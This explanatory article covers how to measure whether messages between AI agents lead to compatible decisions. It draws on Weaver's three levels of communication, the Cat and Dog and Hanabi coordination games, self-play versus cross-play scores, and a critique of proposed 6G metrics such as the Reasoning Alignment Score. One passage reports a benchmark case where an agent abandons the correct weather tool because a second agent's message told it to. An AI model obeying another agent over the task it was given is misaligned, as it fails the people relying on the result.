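# Measuring whether messages between AI agents lead to compatible decisions

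## What can succeed or fail when one agent sends another a message?

An AI agent is a program, sometimes with a robot body, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Developers increasingly assign several agents to one task. For example, robots carry a load together, vehicles share a junction, and language models divide up a software project. The agents send each other messages, and anyone who builds or buys such a system will want to know whether the messages help the agents coordinate.

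A message between agents can work in several senses. Engineers have measured for decades how accurately a channel delivers symbols, and a project manager can usually see whether the job got done. Decision alignment, which lies between message delivery and task completion, is the degree to which the agents' actions are compatible with one another in their situation. It can be low even when every message arrived intact and every receiver understood it.

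### Two robots and a shifting load

*Reasoning-Native Agentic Communication for 6G* (Seo, Seon et al., 2026) describes a thought experiment in which two humanoid robots lift a heavy object together. The leader detects that the weight has suddenly shifted to the left and sends a short coded message for that event. The follower recovers the meaning perfectly, but it has been trained to steady itself by stepping back, so it steps back. The leader's control rule relied on the follower pushing upward, and the lift fails. The example is hypothetical, but it would be ordinary for two robots to have learned to keep their balance in different places.

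What differs between the robots is their *policy*, the rule, explicit or learned, by which an agent turns its observations and the messages it has received into an action. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as

$$a_i = \pi_i(h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has done and observed so far, $\pi_i$ is its policy and $a_i$ is the action that results. A policy may also return probabilities, say a 90% chance of stepping back and a 10% chance of pushing. The history contains only what that one agent has had access to. Two robots at opposite ends of a load will rarely have the same history, and a message is a way of getting something from one history into the other. It does nothing to make $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ alike. Agents whose policies differ, because they come from different developers, models or training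 runs, are *heterogeneous*.

A *joint action* is the combination of actions that all the agents take at one decision point. Suppose the leader holds its end of the load still while it waits for the push. Its policy relied on the joint action ⟨hold, push up⟩, but ⟨hold, step back⟩ occurred. In Amato's cooperative setting, the team receives a single reward, $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which depends on the state of the world $s$ and the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Each agent's action is not scored separately. If the leader had stepped back too, the load might have stayed level, so stepping back was not a mistake in itself.

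Whether two actions fit together depends on the *context*, which means everything relevant about the situation, including the state of the world, the task, the payoffs and the wording of the agents' instructions. For example, no follower can step back if there is a wall right behind them.

### From symbols to outcome

The leader sends its report as symbols. The follower receives symbols, recovers a meaning from them, updates its beliefs about the load and chooses an action. The two robots' actions then produce an outcome. Each of these steps can fail on its own and needs its own measure.

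*Bit-level fidelity* is how accurately the receiver's copy reproduces the transmitted symbols. The usual measure is the bit error rate, the number of wrong bits divided by the number sent. If the leader's code for "load shifting left" has eight bits and one flips on the way, the rate for that message is 1/8, or 12.5%. Engineers also use the block error rate, the share of whole messages that arrive with any error. This step is not solved for modern agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, lists delays, losses, timeouts and messages that never reach their addressee. Older distributed software has explicit mechanisms for catching many such faults, but language-model agents often exchange free-form text that each interprets for itself, and a message with missing content may still read like a complete one.

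*Semantic fidelity* is how accurately the receiver recovers the meaning the sender intended. A receiver can misunderstand a message that arrives without errors, or understand one whose symbols have changed along the way. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (Shao, Cao and Gündüz, 2022) gives an example of each. In the first, a farmer says that the apple looks good, and a grandchild hears every word but thinks of a phone. In the second, Bob says that Carol does not like carrots, Ted passes this on as "Carol dislikes carrots", and Alice understands what Bob meant despite the change in wording.

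Meaning is harder to measure than bits because two meanings can't be compared directly. One alternative is to test how agents use a term. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing two agents the same events, asking each whether the term applies, and comparing the answers wherever both give a definite yes or no. If two robots both give definite answers for forty recorded movements of a load, and differ on whether two of them count as "shifting left", they disagree 5% of the time. Such mismatches also occur in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts records of failed runs by what went wrong. Of the 456 runs with a failure of communication or deliberation, 98 involved agents that interpreted the task, the question or its terms differently.

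The next step, the change in the receiver's beliefs, often goes unmeasured, but *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) defines a measure called belief convergence. It is the number of things both agents know about, from observation or from their partner, divided by the number that at least one of them knows about. If the leader knows about the load, a doorway and a cable on the floor, and the follower knows about only the load and the doorway, belief convergence is 2/3. A message about the cable would raise it to 1.

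Agents with identical beliefs can still choose incompatible actions, which is how the lift fails. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates what language-model agents believe, and the value they attach to each available action, as they move through simple grid worlds presented as text. Its results suggest that some failures come from how an agent turns information into action, even when the relevant information is already available to it. The measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure, so they cannot be used to determine how common this is.

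Decision alignment is about whether the actions the agents have chosen are compatible in the context. Different actions can be compatible, as holding and pushing up would have been. Seo and colleagues propose a score for this step, the Reasoning Alignment Score, based on how similar the agents' chosen actions are in a given context.

Finally, *task success* is whether, or how far, the agents achieved the shared goal. It depends on everything before it and also on things no message could have affected, such as a grip that slips.

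One could object that the follower did not understand the leader perfectly, because it missed that the leader needed a push, and so the failure was semantic. There is good precedent for this objection. *XYEval* (2026) deals with users who want Y but ask an AI agent for X, mistakenly believing that X will bring about Y. The agent receives the request for X exactly as sent and carries it out, but *XYEval* classes the result as a failure of meaning as well as of effect. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, uses speech act theory to describe listeners who hear the words correctly but mistake what the speaker is doing with them. On that view, the leader made a request in the form of a report.

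An evaluator has to define the intended meaning beforehand, because it can't be determined from the message alone. The follower recovered the full meaning if the code stands only for "the load is shifting left", but not if it stands for "push up now". Decision alignment is the same under both readings because it depends on what the robots did, which is a fair reason to measure it separately.

### The three problems of 1949

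The idea that communication can succeed at one level and fail at another goes back to the beginnings of information theory. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) combines a mathematical paper by Claude Shannon with an essay by Warren Weaver. The essay, *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Weaver, 1949), distinguishes three levels. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately symbols are transmitted. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely those symbols convey the intended meaning. Weaver states Level C, the effectiveness problem, as a question: "How effectively does the received meaning affect conduct in the desired way?"

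Shannon's mathematics addresses Level A. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defines the problem as reproducing at one point a message selected at another, and measures what a channel conveys by how much it reduces uncertainty about which message that was:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the receiver's uncertainty before a message arrives and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the leader reports only "left" or "right", each equally often. The follower's initial uncertainty is then one bit. If the channel swaps one report in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so each report conveys about 0.53 bits. With a perfect channel, each report conveys the full bit. The calculation doesn't take into account what "left" means or what a robot should do about it.

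Shannon left meaning out on purpose, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The designer of a telephone line does not know what people will say on it, so the line has to work for every message they might choose. Weaver compares the theory to a telegraph clerk who ignores whether a telegram is sad, joyous or embarrassing but must be ready for all of them. An engineer who ignores content can build one network for any content and prove its maximum speed. Gündüz, Qin and colleagues (2022) write in *Beyond Transmitting Bits* that Shannon may also have wanted a clean mathematical system when nobody had a clear definition of meaning, and they call the approach tremendously successful for voice and data. Weaver also pointed out a sound technical reason to start with Level A, which is that Levels B and C can use only the accuracy it makes possible.

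Because telephone callers were people, they could work out between themselves what was meant and what to do about it, if the line was good enough. Abbaschian cites research in which people in conversation stop to repair some trouble in understanding about once every 1.4 minutes.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 protocols that agents use to communicate with tools or other agents, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent. It found increasingly mature support for delivering messages and checking their format, but little support for clarifying a request or confirming that both sides understood it the same way. In the paper's example, current protocols correctly deliver and parse an instruction to book a flight to Springfield, but have no built-in procedure for asking which Springfield. Developers end up handling such questions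 in prompts and custom code.

Weaver did not think the three levels were cleanly separate, and accepted that one might ultimately judge the division artificial. The dispute over what the leader "meant" supports his view. The levels still help to specify which comparison an evaluator has made.

### One receiver's conduct, two agents' actions

Level C, Weaver's effectiveness problem, is about whether a single receiver acts as somebody, normally the sender, wanted. Like decision alignment, it concerns what agents do, but unlike decision alignment, it does not take into account what the sender itself does next.

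Two variations on the lift show that a message can have the desired effect on the receiver without making the agents' actions compatible, and vice versa. In the first, the follower pushes up, as the leader's policy required, but the leader has meanwhile begun to lower its own end, so the two actions clash. In the second, the follower steps back, which is not what the leader wanted, but the leader feels the movement and steps back as well, so the load stays level.

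Later engineers have moved Level C closer to the problem of coordination. Gündüz and colleagues describe a version in which a controller observes the state of the world and sends signals over a noisy channel to an agent, which acts. The agent's action is the effect of the communication. The agent's state is the context, in a narrower sense of that word, so the same message may have different effects at different times. The controller and agent try to maximise a long-run reward. Shannon's problem is a special case in which the receiver's "action" is a guess at which message the sender chose, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The framework extends to several agents that all send, receive and act, and Gündüz and colleagues say that what matters in that case is the actions the agents take. However, the reward measures how well the team did and does not directly measure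 whether the actions were compatible.

An effective message can also do harm. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) reproduces a benchmark case in which an agent must find the local temperature. Working alone, the agent picks the weather-search tool, which the benchmark lists as the right target. A second agent then sends a message directing it to read the stored messages instead. The agent complies, as the sender wanted, and gets the step wrong. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it is enough to show that a message can influence its receiver as intended without helping it succeed at the task.

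Weaver conceded that words like "desired" and "success" need value judgements behind them. Decision alignment does not escape this. It replaces a judgement about what the sender wanted with a judgement about which joint actions count as compatible, and somebody has to make that judgement before there is anything to measure. For the original lift it is easy enough. With an eight-bit report that arrives intact, and with "the load is shifting left" as the whole of the intended meaning, the four measures give these results:

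| Measure | What the evaluator compares | In the lift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level fidelity | Bits sent and bits received | All eight bits match | Bit error rate of 0% |
| Semantic fidelity | Meaning intended and meaning recovered | Both are "the load is shifting left" | Complete |
| Decision alignment | The two robots' actions, given the context | The leader holds; the follower steps back | Incompatible |
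| Task success | The outcome and the shared goal | The robots do not lift the load | Failure |

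## How can a message arrive intact and the decisions still clash?

A small game called Cat and Dog isolates this failure. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced it in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) for agents that learn by trial and error, and Hayler, Chirra and colleagues gave it to language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

Alice and Bob stand on opposite sides of a wall. Alice's side has a random animal, either a cat or a dog, and Bob's job is to name it. Alice moves first. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, with no loss of points either way. She can remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal. Or she can bail, which ends the game with 1 point. If she doesn't bail, Bob either guesses, which scores 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails, which scores 0.5. Both players receive the same score.

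The light is cheap talk, meaning a message that binds nobody and doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. It is also a perfect channel in Shannon's sense, because Bob always sees the setting Alice chose and the bit error rate is therefore zero. One bit is enough to tell a cat from a dog. But the rules don't specify a code. "On" could stand for either animal, and both codes work equally well. An arbitrary but shared rule like this is a *convention*.

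If Alice's convention is "on means cat" and Bob's is "on means dog", he guesses dog when she has a cat and cat when she has a dog, so they lose 10 points in every game. Alice's animal still determines Bob's guess, so an onlooker who knew their conventions were reversed could always work out the animal from his guess.

### When is a signal worth the risk?

Let $q$ be the probability that Bob shares Alice's convention, and suppose he always guesses. If Alice signals, the expected score is

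$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

Removing the wall subtracts 5 and then adds 10, for a total of 5, as long as Bob names the animal in front of him. Signalling is better only if $20q - 10 > 5$, or $q > 0.75$. If Alice knows nothing about Bob's convention, $q$ is 0.5 and a signal averages 0, which is less than she would get by bailing. If four in five possible partners interpret the light as she does, a signal averages 6, so she should send it.

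The threshold is higher if Bob sometimes bails. If he bails one time in ten, Alice needs $q$ to exceed 0.775. When Bob sees only the light, guessing beats the 0.5 he can get by bailing only if his chance of reading the signal correctly is above 0.525. If the two are strangers with no reason to favour either convention, Alice should therefore remove the wall, and Bob should bail if she signals instead.

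### Two models, two conventions

Hayler and colleagues studied *zero-shot coordination*, in which separately developed agents must work together without having practised or agreed on anything beforehand. They explained this to the models and asked them to aim for high scores with independent partners. The models also knew all the payoffs.

In one game that Hayler and colleagues recorded, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that signalling was risky because there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", and that removing the wall was very safe. It chose the light anyway, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat, and that a rational partner would probably also try for the 10. GPT-5.2 wrote that "the natural convention" was for "on" to mean dog, as a kind of active warning, and guessed dog without considering whether to bail.

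It is fair to call this a failure of meaning, because Alice meant "cat" and Bob understood "dog". A bare light has no meaning apart from the convention, so semantic fidelity and decision alignment fail together.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can receive a message intact and still make decisions that clash. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play the cards of each colour in ascending order, and they help each other with hints such as "these two cards are 1s". Hu and colleagues distinguish what a hint establishes under the rules, which they call *grounded information*, from what a player infers through a convention. A hint that a card is green establishes that it is green, but only partners who have a convention of hinting colours for playable cards can also infer that it is safe to play.

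In a reduced version of Hanabi, Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2 a hint that marked two cards as 1s. One was a yellow 1, which was useless because the pair had already played a yellow 1. The other was a red 1 that they needed, and Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to play it. GPT-5.2 correctly understood that both cards were 1s, but it assumed that a cooperative partner would not hint a useless card, so it played the older card, the yellow 1. The pair lost their only life and all their points.

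Agents that can write to each other freely could settle such questions first, but they often don't. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language models a maze to solve and showed each model about half of it. In one dialogue between two copies of Grok-3, the first copy gave coordinates as (row, column) without stating the order, and the second read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted the models to the mismatch. The first copy also described a cell wrongly, which added to the confusion.

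Nearly all of the 32 models that Davidson and colleagues tested did worse at solving a maze with a copy of themselves than alone. The model o3 began by stating its coordinate system, its starting position and what it needed to know. It did much better with its copy than gpt-4.1-mini did with its own, and gpt-4.1-mini did not begin by stating these things. Across a larger sample of dialogues, pairs that established more of this common ground also tended to get further through the maze.

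### Self-play and cross-play

In *self-play*, an evaluator tests an agent with a copy of itself. In *cross-play*, the partner is an independently produced agent. Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score of agents $i$ and $j$ as

$$J(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2)}{2}$$

where $\pi_i^1$ is agent $i$'s policy in the first role, $\pi_j^2$ is agent $j$'s policy in the second, and $J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$ is the score the two achieve together. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the policies that each agent might produce. The formula also averages over who plays which role, because an agent may be better at sending signals than at reading them.

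Suppose agent A always uses "on means cat" and agent B always uses "on means dog". Each scores 10 in self-play, but their cross-play score is ½(−10 − 10) = −10. Agent C removes the wall when it plays Alice, and bails when it plays Bob and sees only a light. It scores 5 in self-play and ½(5 + 0.5) = 2.75 with either A or B. Ranking the three by self-play would put C last, although it is the only one that never gets a negative score with any of them.

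Self-play scores are a poor measure of an agent's compatibility with unfamiliar partners, because a copy shares all of the agent's arbitrary choices. A score of 10 shows that the agent's signals match its own way of reading them, which is true under any consistent convention. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play on Cat and Dog, then paired them with each other. About half the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

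Hayler and colleagues found the same gap when they asked five language models to write programs that could play both Alice and Bob. The average score was 9.75 when one program played both roles, 2.41 when the two programs came from separate requests to the same model, and −0.51 when they came from different models. Always removing the wall would have scored 5.

Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored a perfect 10 with each other but averaged −1.63 with those of other models. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored 9.17 in self-play but −7.50 with each other, although the −7.50 comes from only three pairings. Many programs matched "cat" with "on" because they treated each as the first item on its list. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they matched "cat" with "off".

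Hayler and colleagues also tested text agents, in which the model chooses each move when its turn comes. For these, self-play means two instances of the same model in different roles. The average scores for four models, including two newer ones, were as follows:

| Alice ↓ / Bob → | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
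| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 7 when paired with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 scored 6 with its own copy, but together they scored −1 whichever of them played Alice. Each score is an average of only five games, so one lost game can change it by several points. An average of −1 could come from three safe games and two losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results as Alice are more informative because it scored exactly 5 in all twenty games, which is possible only if it removed the wall every time.

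A low self-play score can also mislead. In Permuted Levers, two players try to choose the same one of five levers in each of ten rounds, but each has its own scrambled numbering. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged only 2.27 matches out of 10 in self-play, because both players followed the same rule for when to switch or stay. Paired with other models' programs, they averaged 6.20.

### How often do pairs fail?

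An average score can hide occasional failures. One pair might earn 8 points in every game, while another earns 10 in four games out of five and 0 in the fifth. Both average 8. Hayler and colleagues therefore also report a *coordination failure rate*, the share of games with a score at or below a threshold set for that type of game. In Cat and Dog the threshold is 0, so a wrong guess counts as a failure and bailing does not.

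They measured it in nine games, some of which have no message channel at all. The first two columns of results are for text agents in self-play, and the last is for programs by different models in cross-play:

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Programs, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal the animal or reveal it | 53% | 9% | 51% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build a convention over ten rounds | 4% | 16% | 39% |
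| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | Do the same when Alice can't see which signal her button triggers | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card through a move, with one best convention | 23% | 10% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same with two equally good conventions | 21% | 20% | 3% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that soon breaks under two players | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other at a one-person gap | 0% | 2% | 17% |
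| Matrix Game | Meet on one of many equally good cells | 34% | 22% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | Find the same lever despite different numbering | 2% | 2% | 12% |

Hayler and colleagues consider both text agents unreliable in seven of the nine games, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. The results come from self-play, so even copies of the same model often failed to coordinate. In Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast tended to turn the light on regardless of which animal it saw. A light that is always on conveys no information, and Grok's 53% failure rate is about what blind guessing would produce. GPT-5.2 failed less often mainly because, as Alice, it removed the wall about three-quarters of the time.

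The programs' 3% in Tiny Hanabi Fixed is an exception. Different models independently matched move A with card 1 and move C with card 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. This code is as arbitrary as any code for the light, but nearly all the models chose it, so $q$ was high and signalling was worthwhile.

### Do stronger models coordinate better?

The evidence is mixed. Hayler and colleagues had text agents play the same position in Cat and Dog 100 times. Two of the smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually played safe in both roles. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, roughly seventy times the size of Qwen3-14B, turned the light on regardless of the animal.

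More reasoning before each move did not reliably help either. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that, with more reasoning, the smaller models more often imagined a convention and assumed their partner shared it. They report the same trend for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort have standard errors of about 1, which are too large to establish a trend.

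By contrast, three newer models removed the wall more often at higher effort. Claude Opus 5 removed it in none of its turns as Alice at low effort, 13% at medium and 74% at high. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. These percentages cover only Alice's half of the game, and a pair that never removes the wall can still score 10 if both players happen to share a convention. The models' choices also changed when Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals, translated the rules into German or told each model that its partner was an identical copy.

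*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports a similarly weak relationship in a different task, where ten copies of one model work together for twenty rounds. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and tasks completed was 0.16. The model o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 reached 17%. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and because each team consisted of copies of one model, the study did not test how well a model works with other models.

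There is also evidence that capability helps. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the full game of Hanabi, which has a maximum score of 25. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, and putting one Grok 3 Mini into a team of o4-mini players raised the score by as much as 1.7 points. The mixed teams showed no sign of the sharp drop in score that agents trained by self-play often have with unfamiliar partners.

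Ramesh and colleagues call this result preliminary because it comes from one pair of models. Their scoring is also more forgiving, because a team that loses all its lives keeps the points it has earned, whereas in Hayler and colleagues' reduced version the score drops to zero. A clash of conventions can therefore lower Ramesh and colleagues' average score much less.

### Agreeing on how to choose

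Developers who cannot settle a convention for every possible situation might still agree on a general way of choosing. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) framed the problem this way in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they match. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. The nine look alike, so two players who each pick one of them match only one time in nine, and average 0.11 points. Both players should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out. Agents trained by self-play learn to choose a particular 1-point lever, and then fail with agents that learned to choose a different one.

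The Other-Play method trains an agent to do well with a partner that may have swapped any labels that make no difference to the game:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling. In Cat and Dog, it would swap "cat" and "dog" for one player half the time. A signalling policy would then average ½(10) + ½(−10) = 0. Removing the wall would still earn 5, so training would favour that option.

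In full Hanabi, Hu and colleagues (2020) applied Other-Play to the five colours, which are interchangeable. The original agents averaged 23.97 in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. With Other-Play, the cross-play average rose to 15.32 and the self-play average hardly changed.

Language models can play a new game from a description, without training on it, so Hayler and colleagues wrote the shared principle as an instruction, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. Their hand-written version tells agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify such a convention, the agent checks whether an equivalent signalling convention could replace it and whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

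With this text in the prompt, all sixteen pairings of the four text agents in the table averaged exactly 5. Examples of successful coordination from three other games did not produce this result. Among programs written by different models, the average score in Cat and Dog rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and the failure rate fell from 51% to 1%.

This is less impressive than it looks, because the instruction nearly gives away the answer to Cat and Dog. It reduced failure rates in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent and in five for GPT-5.2. In Tiny Hanabi, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 10% to 18%. In Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast's rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to go first. Its average score there still improved from about −150 to −16, because players lose 1,000 points for a broken bridge and only one for each turn of waiting, whereas the failure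 rate treats a long wait and a collapse as equally bad.

Avoiding conventions can also lower scores. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, players have ten rounds in which to establish a code and then benefit from it. Without the instruction, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both revealed the answer in every round, which cut their failure rates to zero but left them with exactly 50 points. Hayler and colleagues prefer this excess of caution to the catastrophic clashes it prevents, which is reasonable when a clash would do serious harm but harder to justify otherwise. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where programs by different models already shared a convention, the instruction lowered their average from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 they could have had by always playing safe.

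Hayler and colleagues also automated the search for a better definition. One model proposed revisions, and the search kept those that improved cross-play between programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The result is a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the agent's partner. It worked better than the hand-written version for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, and modestly improved cross-play between programs written by different models. Neither version improved scores in the reduced game of Hanabi.

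The number of developers who have to adopt a definition depends on the game. In Cat and Dog, it is enough for Alice to have it, because any sensible Bob will name an animal he can see. If only Bob has it, he bails when he sees a signal, and the pair gets 0.5 instead of risking a loss of 10. In Brittle Bridge, one player has to go first while the other waits, and a rule against arbitrary roles does not determine who goes first.

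## Which measure of aligned decisions has been proposed, and what did its first test show?

Hayler and colleagues judged pairs of agents by the points they earned together. In February 2026, Seo and colleagues proposed scoring the agents' choices instead. They wrote for engineers designing 6G, the planned successor to 5G mobile networks, and expect it to connect robots and vehicles that make their own decisions. Engineers usually judge a network by its throughput, delay and reliability. Seo and colleagues added three indicators and a messaging method meant to improve them.

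### The three indicators

The *Reasoning Alignment Score* (RAS) measures how similar the agents' chosen actions are in a given context. Seo and colleagues also describe it as a check on whether sender and receiver "reached a harmonious conclusion", but harmonious actions need not be similar. In the lift, holding and pushing up are in harmony but are different actions, so a score that counted only identical actions would give them zero.

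*Decision Impact per Bit* (DIB) is the improvement in task success divided by the amount of data exchanged. Seo and colleagues define it in words, which amount to

$$\text{DIB} = \frac{S - S_0}{B}$$

where $S$ is the success rate with the messages, $S_0$ is the success rate used for comparison and $B$ is the number of bits. Suppose two robots complete 50% of their lifts without messages, and 90% when they exchange 1,000 bits per lift. The DIB is 40/1,000, or 0.04 percentage points per bit.

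*Mutual Belief Stability* (MBS) is how consistently the agents' internal models stay aligned over a long period, judged by how long and how often they are aligned. It concerns beliefs, so it can be high while the agents' actions conflict. An evaluator would need a test for alignment, such as a minimum level of the belief convergence defined in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, and a rule for combining duration with frequency. Two robots whose models are aligned for 910 cycles out of 1,000 may have had ninety one-cycle lapses or a single ninety-cycle lapse. The long lapse is probably much more dangerous when they are carrying something heavy, but Seo and colleagues give no rule that would distinguish the two cases.

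### Predicting how the receiver will react

A typical semantic system sends a message whenever something meaningful changes. Under the method that Seo and colleagues propose, *mutual agentic reasoning*, the sender first predicts what the receiver will do. In the lift it would work like this:

1. The leader detects that the load has shifted to the left.
2. It consults its model of the follower, which is an estimate of what the follower believes and how it tends to act, and predicts the follower's next action.
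3. If that action fits the leader's plan, the leader sends nothing.
4. If it doesn't fit, the leader looks for a message that would change it. The bare report "load shifting left" would make this follower step back, so the leader adds content to make clear that it needs an upward push.
5. The follower updates its beliefs and acts, and the leader uses what happened to improve its model.

The robots can keep their different policies if the leader's model of the follower is good enough. They also share an *ontology*, a common vocabulary of objects, events and the relations between them. They recalibrate it from time to time because the same term can gradually come to affect each robot differently. Fully simulating another agent's reasoning would be too slow, so Seo and colleagues suggest shallow models learned from past interaction.

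The paper describes the trigger for a message in two ways. In some passages, the sender sends a message when it expects the receiver to choose the wrong action. In others, it does so when it expects their beliefs to differ by more than a set amount. These rules can give different results. If only the leader knows about a cable on the floor, far from the follower's path, their beliefs differ but their actions are still compatible, so only the belief rule might prompt a message.

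Under this method, a follower that receives no message takes the silence as confirmation that its own model is up to date, so silence also carries information. If the leader sends a warning at 20% of moments, the follower gains an average of 0.72 bits per moment just from whether a warning arrives.

Silence can falsely reassure the follower. Suppose the follower would go wrong at 20 moments out of 100. With perfect predictions and a perfect link, the leader sends 20 warnings and is rightly silent 80 times. If the link loses one warning, the follower experiences 81 silences, of which one (1.2%) is misleading. If the link is perfect but the leader fails to foresee five of the errors, five of the 85 silences (5.9%) are misleading. Seo and colleagues propose periodic alignment checks to distinguish deliberate silence from a broken link. Acknowledgements of receipt would also reveal a lost warning,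 but not an error the leader failed to foresee.

Agents sometimes fail to send information their partners need. In one failed task from *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated homes, three agents had to put a picture frame in a particular kitchen cabinet. Only one agent knew which cabinet it was, but that agent was not allowed in the kitchen, and each agent could send just one message. The agent should have immediately told a partner which cabinet to use. *EnactToM* classifies this as a failure to relay critical information.

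### The simulation results

Seo and colleagues compared three kinds of communication in simulation. Classical communication sends all the raw data, semantic communication sends an update when the meaning changes, and agentic communication uses the method above. A dash in the table means the article's text gives no figure.

| Result | Classical | Semantic | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAS in a task for humanoid robots | 42% | 68% | 94% |
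| DIB, relative to semantic | – | 1 | 3.5 |
| MBS over 1,000 cycles | – | 60% | Over 91% |
| Communication overhead, relative to semantic | 180% | 100% | 58% |
| Task success | – | – | 92% |
| Task success after training on different simulators | Below 50% | Below 50% | Above 90% |

The test in the last row comes closest to the problem in the lift. Seo and colleagues trained the agents on simulators with slightly different physics, so that the same observation could lead them to conflicting actions. Sending raw data or accurate meanings did not overcome this, but the agentic system detected the conflicts and sent messages to resolve them. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that a sender should take the receiver's policy into account. However, they report only task success for this test, so we can't tell how RAS behaves under the conditions where it is most needed.

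Some of the rise in RAS from 42% to 68% may come from better understanding as well as better-matched decisions. Seo and colleagues attribute the 42% for classical communication partly to robots misinterpreting each other's physical intent, which is a failure of meaning. RAS cannot separate better understanding from better-matched decisions, because any misunderstanding that changes an action can lower the score.

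Unlike the others, the agentic system predicted reactions, added clarifying content, recalibrated the shared vocabulary and could resynchronise the agents after a conflict. Seo and colleagues credit prediction for the high RAS and recalibration for the high MBS, but they report no test of the system with only one of these features removed.

Agentic communication also had the best result in every row. This is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't establish that RAS is useful as a separate measure. Showing that would require cases in which RAS and task success rank the systems differently, or in which RAS gives early warning of a failure.

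### Details the article leaves out

Seo and colleagues give no formula for similarity. An RAS of 94% could mean that the robots' actions matched 94% of the time, or that their average similarity on a continuous scale was 0.94. If one robot pushes in the right direction with half the required force, that may count as a complete mismatch under the first reading but a partial match under the second.

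Nor do they say how they weighted different contexts. Suppose two robots' actions are aligned at 99% of routine moments but only 50% of the time when the load suddenly shifts. If sudden shifts make up a tenth of the test, the overall score is

$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 94.1\%$$

If emergencies make up half of the cases, the score is 74.5%. Robots can therefore score 94% even if they do no better than chance in an emergency.

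The article gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. If the 94% came from 50 lifts, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 98%. With 5,000 lifts, it would extend less than one percentage point either way. Seo and colleagues describe the simulator only as a "high-fidelity multi-agent environment", so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

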